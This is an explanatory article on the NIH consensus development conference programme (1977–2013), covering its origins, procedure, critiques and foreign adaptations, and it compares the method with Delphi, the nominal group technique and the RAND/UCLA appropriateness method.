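# Consensus development conferences and expert panels as a way of judging uncertain evidence

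## What is a consensus development conference, and why did the NIH start holding them?

A consensus development conference is a public meeting at which a panel hears evidence from outside speakers, deliberates in private and issues a consensus statement, which answers a short list of questions set by the organisers. The panel usually has ten to fifteen members from several disciplines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of the country's medical research, held its first such conference in September 1977 and continued the programme, in a three-day format, until 2013.

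The conferences are for decisions that cannot wait until the research is finished. Perry (1988), in *Consensus Development*, gives two examples from the 1970s: coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery, and electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour. Both had entered ordinary practice before anyone had adequately studied their safety, efficacy or cost, but doctors still had to choose treatments for their patients. Sometimes there are few studies, sometimes the studies conflict, and sometimes they are sound but cover patients quite unlike the one who needs treatment. Somebody has to judge what the evidence supports in the meantime, and a consensus conference is one way of deciding who does it and how.

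### Kinds of evidence and kinds of agreement

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment or its alternative by chance, so in a large enough trial the groups differ in little except the treatment. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to patients whose treatment they did not assign. Such studies are often the only evidence available, but they can mislead. For example, if surgeons operate mainly on fitter patients, the operation will look better than it is. In a systematic review, reviewers search for and appraise all studies on a question, using a method they fix in advance. A clinical guideline recommends how clinicians should care for a given type of patient, and may draw on any of these sources as well as consensus statements.

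Informal consensus is what a committee reaches when it talks until the chair senses agreement, or what a textbook author means by accepted practice. A formal consensus method combines expert judgements using steps and rules that the organisers fix in advance. The NIH conference was somewhere in between, because its timetable, roles and questions followed written guidelines, but agreement came from private discussion.

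Reliability is the degree to which a second panel, or the same panel again, would give the same judgement. Validity is the degree to which a judgement is right. Researchers test validity by comparing the judgement with research evidence or later results. A panel can be reliable without being valid, for instance when a whole profession shares a mistake. Bias is a systematic pull in one direction. It can come from the studies, the choice of speakers or the panellists' own interests, and adding more panellists with the same leaning does not reduce it.

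### Pressure from Congress and the white paper of 1977

Interest in technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's effects, costs and risks, grew throughout the 1970s as medical innovation sped up and costs rose. In March 1976 Senator Jacob Javits wrote to Donald Fredrickson, the new director of the NIH, that doctors had often accepted innovations that later proved dangerous or of limited value. In December Senator Edward Kennedy asked whether some institution should be permanently responsible for reviewing old practices as well as new ones. Fredrickson commissioned a study, led by Perry, of what role the NIH should play.

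In the resulting white paper, NIH (1977) wrote that some proven treatments reached patients too slowly and some unproven ones too soon. It blamed both problems in large part on the lack of a formal process for deciding when a finding was ready for use. Doctors learned of new findings through journals, meetings and courses, but they often could not tell how far a claim reflected the opinion of the best-informed researchers. Most practising doctors also had no regular contact with those researchers, since only about 250 of some 7,000 American hospitals were teaching hospitals.

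The proposed remedy began with a "technical consensus", in which the research community would agree on what a new finding meant for patients, whether anyone had adequately tested its safety and efficacy, and what work remained. An "interface consensus", organised at a level above the NIH, would then bring in the people who deliver, pay for and regulate care to consider cost, law and ethics. The white paper likens researchers to sellers and the health care system to buyers, on the idea that separate roles make a premature sale less likely. To protect the NIH, it also includes repeated warnings against drifting into regulation or setting authoritarian standards of care, which researchers saw as a threat to the agency's main work.

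In one appendix, Martin Cummings, director of the National Library of Medicine, described plans for a computerised data bank of short summary statements, starting with viral hepatitis. Each statement would carry an assessment of how much confidence it deserved, and experts would revise the bank as new studies appeared. By contrast, NIH lists each consensus statement in its original wording, whatever research has since found, and calls it a "snapshot in time".

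The first conference was on detecting breast cancer, particularly by mammography (X-ray examination of the breast). According to Markle and Chubin's *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* (1987), the Office of Medical Applications of Research (OMAR), which would administer the programme, was formally established a year later, on 4 October 1978. The following month, Congress created a separate National Center for Health Care Technology to handle the interface half. Jacoby writes in *Sponsorship and Role of Consensus Development Programs within National Health Care Systems* that the Center closed in 1981 because of budgetary and political pressure, after two years of operation and one conference, a follow-up to the NIH's own on bypass surgery.

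The NIH continued with only the technical half. Markle and Chubin cite evaluators at the University of Michigan who found that only 5 of the 84 questions put to panels from 1980 through 1982 touched on an economic, legal or ethical issue. So a panel could find an operation safe and effective without considering whether it was worth the money.

### What the NIH meant by consensus

In 1978, Fredrickson said the aim was "to hasten resolution of scientific issues", especially those with important social dimensions, by laying out what the data did and did not show. OMAR's criteria for choosing topics followed from this aim. A topic had to matter for public health, involve a scientific controversy or a gap between knowledge and practice, and have enough evidence for a panel to assess. The answer also had to depend on technical grounds and not mainly on the panellists' values. These criteria are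 in tension because a question with plenty of good evidence is less likely to be controversial.

Perry lists three dictionary senses of "consensus": solidarity in belief, unanimity, and the collective opinion of most of those concerned. The NIH adopted the last, which leaves room for dissent. Panels could include a minority opinion in their statements, but they had done so only twice, according to *Consensus Development at the NIH*, a 1990 review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health.

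Many doctors expected the programme to turn into regulation anyway. Perry recalls complaints about "cookbook therapy" and government-appointed committees. The head of the American College of Surgeons suggested that surgeons boycott the conferences, and one medical society threatened to sue the NIH and the participants in a conference. The history *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018) presents the programme as an unusual attempt to take the politics out of research and practice, by administrators who wanted to inform doctors without appearing to regulate them. Markle and Chubin argue instead that the conferences contained controversy without resolving it, and made uncertain science look officially agreed. Their detailed evidence comes from the 1983 conference on liver transplantation, which may not be typical because NIH officials themselves regarded it as a political request. The two accounts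 are compatible, because keeping cost and ethics off the agenda made the NIH look less like a regulator but also left the most political part of a dispute untouched.

### A court, a scientific meeting and a town meeting

Observers have described the programme's format as a mixture of a court, a scientific meeting and a town meeting, and the Institute of Medicine adopted the description. Impartial people hear the evidence and decide, as in a court. Speakers present their work and discuss it with peers, as at a scientific meeting, and anyone interested may comment, as at a town meeting. Baratz reports audiences of between 200 and 1,100 people in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*.

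OMAR's staff preferred to compare the conference to a trial. The questions were the charge, the talks and audience comments were the evidence, and the panel was a jury whose verdict was the consensus statement. Unlike most jurors, panellists were urged to question the witnesses. The format has experts testify but leaves the decision to others, because the people who know most about an operation often perform it or have built a career on studying it.

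The models are not fully compatible. A court tests its witnesses by cross-examination, which speakers at a scientific meeting do not expect. Jacoby's slightly different list of models includes collective bargaining. This is an awkward model for a body meant to judge evidence, because negotiators look for wording that both sides can sign, whether or not it is the best reading of the data. Excessive compromise was among the complaints about the programme that the Institute of Medicine collected.

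### Was the "science court" the model?

The court element may have had a more specific source, the science court. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed this institution in 1967 to settle the factual side of disputes over technology, and journalists later gave it its name. Experts would argue opposing scientific positions in public before judges who were scientists from neighbouring fields. The judges would rule only on the facts and leave policy to others. A task force under President Ford worked out the details, and some 250 people attended a colloquium on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Jimmy Carter then took office with other priorities. Jurs (2010) writes in *Science Court* that the proposal had stalled by 1978 and never got the full-scale test its supporters wanted.

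The claim of a direct link comes from Jacoby (1993), who writes in *Consensus Development at NIH* that Fredrickson conceived the NIH programme with the science court as a model. The timing fits, but the rest of the record gives the claim little support. Neither the white paper nor Perry's history mentions a science court, and Markle and Chubin treat the two as separate proposals. Jacoby quotes Fredrickson's 1976 Senate testimony, but the quoted passage is about moving new technology into practice faster.

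The white paper called for agreement among those most knowledgeable about a problem, and it guarded against conflicts of interest by inviting every relevant side. That plan did not much resemble a court either. The different idea of a jury of people without a stake in the question seems to have taken shape during what Jacoby describes as five years of experimentation before the NIH codified the format. The people involved probably knew about the science court, and it may well have influenced Fredrickson, but the documents do not show that anyone copied it.

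The NIH left out much of it, including advocates assigned to each side, the right of cross-examination, and a rule against agencies sponsoring hearings in which they had an interest. Jacoby blames these omissions for much of what went wrong later. At the 1985 conference on chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery, for instance, he found that only the case in favour was well represented.

In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) describes a small trial of the procedure in a dispute over the health effects of high-voltage power lines. Mazur took part in it after sitting on the task force and drafting most of its interim report with Kantrowitz, who ran a few other trials at universities. When opponents had to write down their factual claims and answer each other's, they disagreed about less than anyone had thought, and existing data could not settle the points that remained. Mazur concluded that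 the judges were unnecessary and that a referee could help both sides list what they did and did not agree on. The NIH had instead kept the judges and dropped the advocates. These informal trials are weak evidence, but they raise a difficulty for any panel. When a question is open because data are missing, the panel can either report the gap or go beyond the evidence.

### Scale and spread

The NIH had issued more than 160 consensus statements by the time it retired the programme in 2013, according to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*. The topics included bypass surgery, the Pap smear and travellers' diarrhoea. The NIH originally intended the conferences to assess emerging technologies, but even in the early years panels also took up widely used treatments that nobody had properly examined.

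Other countries followed quickly. Around 1989, in *Format and Conduct of Consensus Development Conferences*, McGlynn, Kosecoff and Brook compared ten programmes in nine countries. Most had adapted the NIH model. Sweden held its first conference in 1982, on hip replacement, about two months after an NIH conference on the same subject, and added a question about cost. In Britain the King's Fund, a charitable and academic institution that trained health service managers, opened its programme in 1984 with a conference on bypass surgery. British surgeons were then doing slightly more than 10 bypass operations per 100,000 people, compared with more than 80 in the United States. Half of the King's Fund panel were not clinicians, and the panel considered what more operations would mean for the National Health Service's fixed budget. In the Netherlands an organisation of physicians ran the conferences,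 and Dutch hospitals used the conclusions to assess the quality of their own care. A French attempt in 1987 failed because the sponsoring research institute could not get the social security administration and the doctors' organisations to take part.

Jacoby argues that the conferences differ in scope because their sponsors differ. A research agency asks about safety and efficacy, while a health planner also asks about cost. This is plausible, but with so few countries, and such different health systems, it is hard to separate the sponsor's effect from other influences. In one of his examples, Israel held a conference on positron emission tomography (PET), a scanning technique, and the panel found it not ready for clinical use. The United States had begun to plan a PET conference too, but Jacoby writes that it was cancelled once the planners saw that the recommendation would be negative.

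In Denmark, two kinds of meeting go by nearly the same name. The Danish medical conferences, which began in 1983, resembled the NIH's, with doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives on the panel. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* reports that the first panel declined to recommend general mammography screening, although the experts who testified favoured it. The format then moved into other fields, and for some of those conferences the organisers filled the panel with ordinary citizens, who prepared over two weekend seminars. The Danish Board of Technology developed this lay version, which is what "consensus conference" often means outside medicine. In 1992 one such panel considered genetic engineering in animal breeding. According to the Context Institute, it judged that engineering new pets would be "entirely unacceptable",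 but that using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment would be ethical. Validity, in the sense of a check against research evidence or later results, applies to a medical panel's finding that a treatment works, which a better trial could show to be wrong, but not to the citizens' moral judgement about pets.

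## How did an NIH panel get from the evidence to a statement in three days?

A conference took two and a half days, but the NIH usually spent 12 to 15 months preparing for it, and occasionally as little as five. Baratz describes the procedure used at the end of the 1980s, drawing on OMAR's written guidelines and what its staff told her.

Usually one of the NIH's institutes proposed a topic, and OMAR and the institute checked it against OMAR's four criteria, which concerned the topic's importance, the controversy over it, the evidence and the role of value judgements. A likely effect on costs or prevention counted in a topic's favour, as did public interest. Choosing a topic could take from two months to more than a year. Political pressure sometimes overrode the requirement for enough evidence. In April 1980 staff at the institute that covered digestive diseases told OMAR that liver transplantation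 was "still largely an experimental procedure", but the NIH held a conference on it in 1983.

### Who chose the questions, the speakers and the panel?

A planning committee of NIH staff, the future panel chair and a few outside researchers drafted the questions and the programme, and nominated the speakers and panellists. These choices determined much of what a panel could find. Only the chair sat on both the committee and the panel. This gave continuity, but it also meant that one person helped to choose the questions, speakers and panellists, and then led the panel's discussion. *Recommendations for Program Function*, part of the Institute of Medicine's 1990 review, reports that a majority of the review committee thought the benefits of this overlap outweighed the risk, but some members disagreed.

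Most panels had four to six questions. These typically covered whether the technology worked, what its risks were, which patients should have it and, last, what research should come next. OMAR wanted questions that a panel could answer from data and that were precise enough for anyone to see whether the panel had reached consensus.

Panellists came from four groups: researchers in the field, clinicians who used the technology, methodologists such as biostatisticians, and public representatives such as lawyers, ethicists, economists or patients. OMAR excluded federal employees so that the government would not appear to steer the result. The NIH later settled on 12 or 13 members as an effective panel size. It paid members' travel costs but no fee. The speakers were experts on the topic and could hold strong views about it, but OMAR told them to present all the relevant data.

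About three months before the conference, panellists received a literature search from the National Library of Medicine. The institute's coordinator decided how many years it covered and which keywords the librarians used. Abstracts of the talks followed at least a month before the conference. Meanwhile the chair had divided the panel into subcommittees, one for each question, and each subcommittee outlined an answer. OMAR asked the subcommittees not to write their outlines as continuous prose.

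In 1982, University of Michigan evaluators recommended that panellists write full first drafts before the conference, to leave less work for the last night. The Institute of Medicine later disagreed, because a draft could make it look as if the panel had already made up its mind and could narrow the discussion to arguments for or against the draft. It proposed giving the panel a neutral background paper instead.

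### From balanced to neutral panels

OMAR tried both balanced panels, which had equal numbers of advocates from each side, and neutral panels, which had only people with no published position on the question. By the late 1980s it used neutral panels because, according to Jacoby (quoted by Baratz), discussions in balanced panels tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate".

McGlynn and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two designs. Members of a balanced panel already know the evidence and can argue about it in detail, but they may find no meaningful middle ground. Neutral panellists are freer to decide on the evidence, but the organisers may struggle to teach them enough about a complex technology to make an informed judgement. Neutral panellists also depend more on the speakers, because they know less and are less able to question a persuasive talk. So the change moved part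 of the problem of bias from the choice of panellists to the choice of speakers. Jacoby's reason concerns how the meetings went, so it doesn't show whether neutral panels were right more often.

OMAR checked neutrality by searching the literature for anything a nominee had published on the topic. This would miss a surgeon who performed an operation every week but had never written about it. The NIH rules of about 2008 also excluded anyone with a financial or career interest in the topic. These rules were hard to apply because they called for researchers active in the area but ruled out those with research interests in the topic itself. In practice the organisers had to find people who worked near the topic but not on it, such as a heart specialist who had not worked on the drug in question. They did not always succeed. Jacoby, a former OMAR officer, writes that the chairs of several conferences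 were doing research on the topic or had taken a side.

### A day and a half of evidence and a night of drafting

The panel met in private the day before the conference opened. Members handed in their outlines, discussed the procedure and sketched the statement. Each subcommittee was to write the answer to its own question, but every panellist was responsible for the whole statement and had to follow all the talks.

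On the first morning OMAR's director delivered the charge to the panel, and the talks began. Each speaker had 15 to 30 minutes, and the programme allowed about half an hour of discussion for every hour of talks. Panellists asked their questions first, followed by the audience and other speakers. An NIH handout from about 2009 gives the usual number of speakers as 21. If each spoke for 20 minutes, the talks and discussion would take ten and a half hours, or most of a day and a half, with about ten minutes of questions per speaker shared between the panel and an audience of several hundred. Jacoby writes that there was never enough time for the audience, so the panel had to reconcile conflicting data by itself.

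The panel began drafting on the first evening. After another half-day of talks, it returned to closed session and stayed there until it had a complete draft. Some panels worked into the early hours of the third day. The coordinators from OMAR and the sponsoring institute sat in to check statistics and make sure the draft followed the guidelines, which did not allow recommendations addressed to a particular person or agency. Someone from the Food and Drug Administration was usually available to explain what it had approved.

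On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud to the speakers and the public, who could object or suggest changes. The panel then withdrew to consider their comments. By about 2008 it had roughly three hours for this, and spent the first 10 to 15 minutes reviewing a press release that NIH communications staff had written to highlight its conclusions. The chair then summarised the findings in plain language for about five minutes at a press conference, and the panel took questions for the rest of the hour. In the 1980s panellists had about two more weeks to send in corrections, which were mostly stylistic. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* then published most of the statements.

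Planners or a chair twice brought in a science writer to help draft the statement. Both attempts failed because the panellists would not accept editing by an outsider.

At one institute, the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, panels first met 12 to 18 months before the conference. They analysed the literature themselves and wrote a draft report, which the institute circulated widely for comment. At the public conference the panel presented a summary, heard criticism and new data, and then wrote the consensus statement. Circulating the draft early gave critics time to read the evidence before responding. These conferences cost about $275,000 each, more than the standard format.

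### Agreement without a vote

The procedure did not specify how many panellists had to agree. Under the NIH's definition, agreement among most of them would have been enough, but panels took no formal votes, and McGlynn and colleagues concluded that the implied standard was unanimity. A later review of panel methods, *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describes the NIH's statements as requiring 100 per cent agreement. By 1990 the programme had held more than 75 conferences and printed two minority opinions. The 1980 conference on cervical cancer screening was one of those that recorded dissent.

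Panels may have printed so little dissent because the panellists really did agree. The topic criteria favoured questions that evidence could answer, and neutral panellists had no published position to defend. But the panellists may also have chosen wording vague enough for everyone to accept, or the dissenters may have given up. McGlynn and colleagues suspected that many members of groups this size never voice their opinions, and that after midnight some agree because they are too tired to keep arguing. Without votes, no one can tell afterwards which of these happened.

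Jacoby thought vague wording was a real problem. His example was the 1992 conference on laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small cuts. The panel endorsed the operation as largely safe when done by a competent surgeon. Many surgeons were still learning it at the time, but the panel gave patients no guidance on how to find a competent one. It may have left this out because it lacked data on individual surgeons, but in that case it could have written that the data were missing.

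One remedy was to define consensus beforehand. Baratz lists three rules that Fink and colleagues had suggested in 1984: adopt whatever a set percentage of members supports, adopt whatever gets a mean rating of at least 3 out of 5, or drop whatever a set percentage vigorously opposes. Suppose nine of twelve panellists rate a recommendation 4, and the other three rate it 1 and strongly object. The recommendation would pass under a 70 per cent threshold and under the mean-rating rule, with a mean of 3.25, but it would fail if opposition from 20 per cent were enough to block it. An NIH panel in this position had no rule, so the outcome depended on the chair, how long the three held out and what compromise wording somebody could find.

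### Decision analysis at six conferences

At six conferences between 1984 and 1986, the NIH tried to make the reasoning more explicit by using decision analysis, a method for comparing options whose outcomes are uncertain. Analysts list the possible strategies and the possible outcomes of each, estimate the probability of every outcome from the data, and give each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. For each strategy, they multiply each outcome's probability by its utility and add the results to get an expected value. They then do a sensitivity analysis, changing the assumptions to see whether the ranking of strategies changes.

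Suppose an operation kills 5 per cent of patients and cures the rest, while a drug keeps everyone alive with moderate symptoms. If death counts as 0, full health as 1 and life with the symptoms as 0.9, the operation scores 0.95 and the drug 0.90. The drug becomes the better choice if the operation kills more than 10 per cent, or if patients rate life with the symptoms above 0.95. Two panellists who disagree about the operation can then find out whether they disagree about the death rate, which data might settle, or about how bad the symptoms are, which patients should judge.

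The six conferences covered ultrasound in pregnancy, oestrogen for preventing osteoporosis (thinning of the bones), limb-sparing treatment of certain cancers, registries of bone marrow donors, chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery, and blood testing for the virus now called HIV. According to Baratz, some panels relied on the analysis to answer the audience's questions about their draft, while others made little use of it. One NIH coordinator thought it had added nothing. Jacoby and the physician Stephen Pauker reviewed the experience in 1986. They thought the method was worth refining and wanted planners to explain its advantages and limits more plainly to panellists.

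A model of this kind was also hard to reconcile with the NIH's rules, because it requires a number for how patients value each outcome, and OMAR chose topics so that the answer would not depend mainly on value judgements. The limb-sparing conference was one of the six, yet Jacoby complains that it avoided discussing amputees' quality of life. Without some view of that quality of life, a panel cannot say how much extra risk of the cancer returning is worth accepting to keep a leg.

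### How did other countries change the format?

The programmes that McGlynn and colleagues compared had panels of 9 to 18 people. At least four used neutral panels and three used balanced ones. For its first conference, on bypass surgery, the British programme chose as chair a respected neurosurgeon, who did not perform the operation. The Swedish panels had no single chair, and leadership passed between experts as the subject changed. The programmes differed more in how much the organisers prepared in advance and how the panel finished its text.

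| Programme | Panel | Before the conference | Writing and deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NIH | Neutral | Questions, literature search, abstracts | Overnight session; panel decides without a vote |
| Britain, King's Fund | Neutral, half non-medical | Textbook material, readings, abstracts; no advance drafting | No overnight session; panel decides without a vote |
| Netherlands | Mainly experts and delegates of scientific associations | Five to ten meetings and a draft statement | Audience says whether it agrees; staff help finish the text one to three months later |
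| Switzerland | Balanced | Literature synthesis and a draft statement | No overnight session; chair decides |
| Canada, university research group | Balanced | Literature synthesis and a first round of ratings | Anonymous ratings in a private meeting |
| Canada, task force on health check-ups | Balanced, all academics | Graded evidence | No public meeting; four to eight revisions over one to two years |

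McGlynn and colleagues liked the overnight session least of all the parts of the NIH model. It produced a statement quickly, but they feared that the result would reflect "the opinions of those with stamina". They thought the gain in quality from adding a day or two could be worth the extra money and the greater difficulty of recruiting experts. They offered no measurements of how tiredness affected statements, but their common-sense objection is fairly strong. The British and Swiss programmes had managed without a night session. Later organisers also allowed more time. At an Italian surgical conference in Genoa in 2015, which *"Complex abdominal wall" management* describes as freely adapted from the NIH's standards, the panel read its draft statements to the audience on the second day and finished the text a month later.

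Drafting in advance, as the Dutch and Swiss did, had the drawback that the Institute of Medicine pointed out, and the King's Fund did not allow it. Members of the Canadian research group instead privately rated a list of scenarios before they met, and the organisers used the ratings to find the points of disagreement and give them most of the discussion time. McGlynn and colleagues favoured this approach, and more generally wanted panels to vote or take polls, so that a member could disagree with one recommendation without endangering the rest. McGlynn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had helped to develop the rating method, so she and her co-authors were not entirely neutral.

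They also criticised how the conferences handled evidence. Few programmes reviewed the literature systematically, and most statements did not cite the studies behind them, so a reader could not tell whether a recommendation was based on a randomised trial or a speaker's confident assertion. The lay half of a panel was at a particular disadvantage if it first heard complex evidence in a 20-minute talk. They wrote that nobody had shown that the NIH model gave replicable results or was better than the alternatives.

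### The 1990 review and what the NIH changed

The Institute of Medicine's review, which the NIH had requested, reached similar conclusions. It recommended that analysts statistically combine the results of several studies, in a meta-analysis, before the panel met. Speakers would submit their positions and key articles in advance, and would present unpublished work only in exceptional cases. The review also recommended grading each piece of evidence. The scale it suggested as a model puts randomised trials at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Among those opinions, it ranks group opinions reached by a formal technique first, then informal consensus, then one person's view. An NIH panel's agreement would have counted as informal consensus, second from last on the scale, which is reasonable if the panel went beyond the studies.

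The Institute of Medicine recommended that each panel agree on a working definition of consensus before it started and print that definition in its statement, along with any well-reasoned minority opinions or a note that there were none. The review also suggested a professional facilitator to stop strong personalities from dominating, a panellist to act as devil's advocate, conferences of up to four days, and further trials of decision analysis. The Institute's *Recommendations for Program Structure* proposes that the NIH also cover economic, social and ethical questions, through a second panel if necessary. These changes would cost more, and the review advised the NIH to hold fewer conferences if it could not find the money.

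Three years later Jacoby wrote that the NIH had not adopted the main proposals, including the wider scope and the advance synthesis of evidence. The guidelines did keep changing, and *The NIH Consensus Development Program* (Ferguson, 1996) traces 18 years of modifications and prints the 1995 version in full. For a conference in August 2000, NIH's *Consensus Statements* lists three bases for the panel's conclusions: the talks, the audience's comments and the closed deliberations. By 2008 the NIH had made its largest change, adding to the top of that list a systematic review prepared under contract with the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

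The agency commissioned each review from one of its Evidence-based Practice Centers. Panellists received it about six weeks before the conference and discussed it at a one-day meeting about two weeks later, where they could identify controversial points and decide what to ask individual speakers. At the conference, three of the 21 or so speakers presented the review's findings. These reviews dealt with the weakness that both the Institute of Medicine and McGlynn and colleagues had found most serious, by giving a neutral panel a shared account of the evidence that did not come from advocates. Panellists could now notice when a speaker left something out.

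The NIH improved the material its panels read, but other parts of the procedure, including how panels reached decisions, hardly changed. Around 2008, an NIH institute's coordinator still usually chaired the planning committee, although the Institute of Medicine had wanted an outsider. The statements still concentrated on safety and efficacy, with costs and ethics as context. Panels could print minority views, but the NIH still did not define consensus or set a voting rule, and panels still drafted their statements on the afternoon and evening of the second day.

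Ferguson and Sherman (2001), in *Panelists' Views of 68 NIH Consensus Conference*, compared surveys of 68 successive panels and found that panellists' views were generally positive throughout. Most of the conferences that panellists rated badly came early in the programme, which the authors interpret as approval of later changes. Both authors worked for the NIH, and panellists may be inclined to think well of a statement they spent a night writing. The surveys are weaker evidence that the statements improved than that the meetings ran more smoothly.

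The NIH also split the programme in two. If a topic lacked adequate evidence, the NIH could now hold a state-of-the-science conference, which followed the same timetable and rules but aimed to summarise what researchers knew and recommend further studies. This eased the old conflict between choosing controversial topics and requiring good evidence, but it also narrowed the purpose of the original format. According to the NIH handout, consensus conferences are for topics with very good evidence that has not yet reached ordinary practice, and state-of-the-science conferences are for topics with weak or contradictory evidence. By 2013 the topic criteria in NIH's *FAQs* no longer required that the answer be free of value judgements, and instead required that the topic concern a variety of interested groups. Under these later rules, the bypass surgery and fetal monitoring of the 1970s would have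 gone to a state-of-the-science conference.

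## How do Delphi, the nominal group technique and the RAND/UCLA method work?

NIH panels settled their differences by talking, without formal votes. In the Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, the organisers collect each member's judgement in private and combine the judgements by a rule. Members can disagree without having to hold out against a tired group, and their disagreement is visible in the numerical results.

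*Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998) reviews the many reasons psychologists had found to distrust ordinary meetings. People sometimes go along with a group even on a question as simple as which of several lines is longest. Only one person can speak at a time, which limits how many ideas a meeting can cover. Members who want to reach agreement may settle on one solution before they have looked at the others, and a powerful or talkative member can sway the rest of the group.

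### Delphi: questionnaires in place of a meeting

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the early 1950s for military forecasting. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after several more questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360. The report was secret for about ten years. When Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method in a journal, they said its purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

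Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features of the procedure and the fault in meetings that each should reduce:

- Respondents answer anonymously, so that a dominant person has less influence. Dalkey notes that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know.
- Between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers. This controlled feedback cuts out what Dalkey calls noise, meaning talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group and does not help to solve the problem.
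- The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer when all are in order). Nobody has to give in for the group to have an answer, and every member's final opinion counts towards it.

The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are. If the true value lies above the median, every answer below the median is further from the truth, and the reverse holds if the true value lies below it. Dalkey acknowledges that this guarantee is weak, but it holds even if the experts are badly wrong, and picking one expert at random offers no better guarantee.

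*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, by Olaf Helmer (cited as Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), describes an early version of Delphi in which respondents filled in four questionnaires. The organisers worked out the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invited anyone whose answer fell outside it to defend or reconsider that answer.

Medical researchers now mostly use Delphi to agree on statements, such as criteria for good prescribing, rather than to estimate numbers. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, set out the usual steps. The organisers draw up statements from the literature, from practice or from an opening round of open questions. Panellists rate each statement, often from 1 to 9, and can add comments. In the next round, each panellist sees their own earlier ratings, the panel's median ratings and a selection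 of the comments, then rates the same statements again. Most studies stop after two rating rounds because more panellists drop out with each round.

Delphi panels commonly have about 15 members, though Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, found panels of four to several thousand people. Two rounds take at least a month and often two to six months. Panellists don't have to travel, but they can't question each other, so it may be hard to find out why they disagree. Murphy and colleagues therefore advise organisers to send panellists the reasons people gave as well as the numbers. Limited research evidence supports this advice.

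### The nominal group technique: write first, talk later

Delbecq and Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971, after studying how committees make decisions. They were mainly concerned that some ideas never come up in ordinary meetings, because people hold back half-formed thoughts, leave the thinking to others, or spend the meeting on whatever somebody suggested first. Their technique has members work side by side without interacting for part of the meeting, so they are a group in name only, or "nominal".

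McMillan and colleagues describe four stages of the nominal group technique. Members first write down their own ideas in silence for up to 20 minutes. The facilitator then takes one idea from each person in turn, without discussion, and writes it up word for word, continuing until nobody has anything to add. Next, the group goes through the list, clarifying each idea and merging those that overlap. Finally, each member privately picks a fixed number of ideas, often five, and gives five points to the most important, four to the next and so on, and the facilitator adds up the points. A session on one question takes about an hour and a half to two hours, and McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven members.

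Adding up points favours ideas with broad, moderate support. Suppose three members of a group of seven give idea A five points each and the other four leave it off their lists, while six members give idea B three points each. B wins by 18 points to 15, although nobody thought it the most important. A group setting priorities may want that result, but a reader who sees only the totals would not know that A had divided the group.

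Participants vote privately, but during the discussion everyone can see who proposed what, so a patient may hesitate to contradict a surgeon. Organisers therefore often hold separate groups for people of similar status. This makes it easier to speak, but the patient and the surgeon never hear each other's arguments unless the organisers add a joint session.

### The RAND/UCLA method: rating hundreds of scenarios

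Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in the mid-1980s to measure how often doctors overuse or underuse a procedure. The physician Robert Brook saw the need for it because he was concerned that some patients were having unnecessary operations while others were missing operations they needed. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that the method was meant to give more detailed judgements than trials often can, taking into account a patient's symptoms, medical history and test results.

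The panellists rate scenarios, each describing one type of patient. One of the manual's examples is a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two heart arteries (but not in the first part of the most important one), a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. The researchers build the list by combining such variables, and it can have from about 200 to more than 3,000 scenarios. They also define every term and review the literature. The review takes at least six months of work if nobody has done one before.

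A procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Panellists rate each scenario from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). A 5 means either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Panellists are to imagine an average patient with an average doctor in an average hospital.

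Panellists do the first round of ratings at home, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. With practice they rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, so a list of 2,000 takes 10 to 13 hours. They then meet for a day or two. Each gets a form showing their own first ratings and the spread of everyone else's, without names. A moderator, usually a doctor who does not specialise in the procedure, focuses the discussion on the scenarios where ratings differ most. After discussing each group of scenarios, the panellists privately rate every scenario in that group again.

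The meeting helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. For example, if a scenario mentions "mild angina", some panellists may be thinking of patients with almost no symptoms and others of patients with more. The panel can then split the scenario in two and rate each part. If the panellists were thinking of the same patient and still disagree, the moderator accepts the disagreement and moves on.

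Some projects add a third round, in which panellists rate whether the appropriate procedures are also necessary. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small. Researchers need this stricter category to measure underuse, because a doctor who doesn't offer a procedure that is only appropriate may have done nothing wrong.

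### The four methods side by side

| | Delphi | Nominal group technique | RAND/UCLA method | Consensus development conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires before or instead of a meeting | Yes | No | Yes, before the meeting | No |
| Private judgements | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both rounds | No |
| Formal feedback of the group's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Face-to-face meeting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
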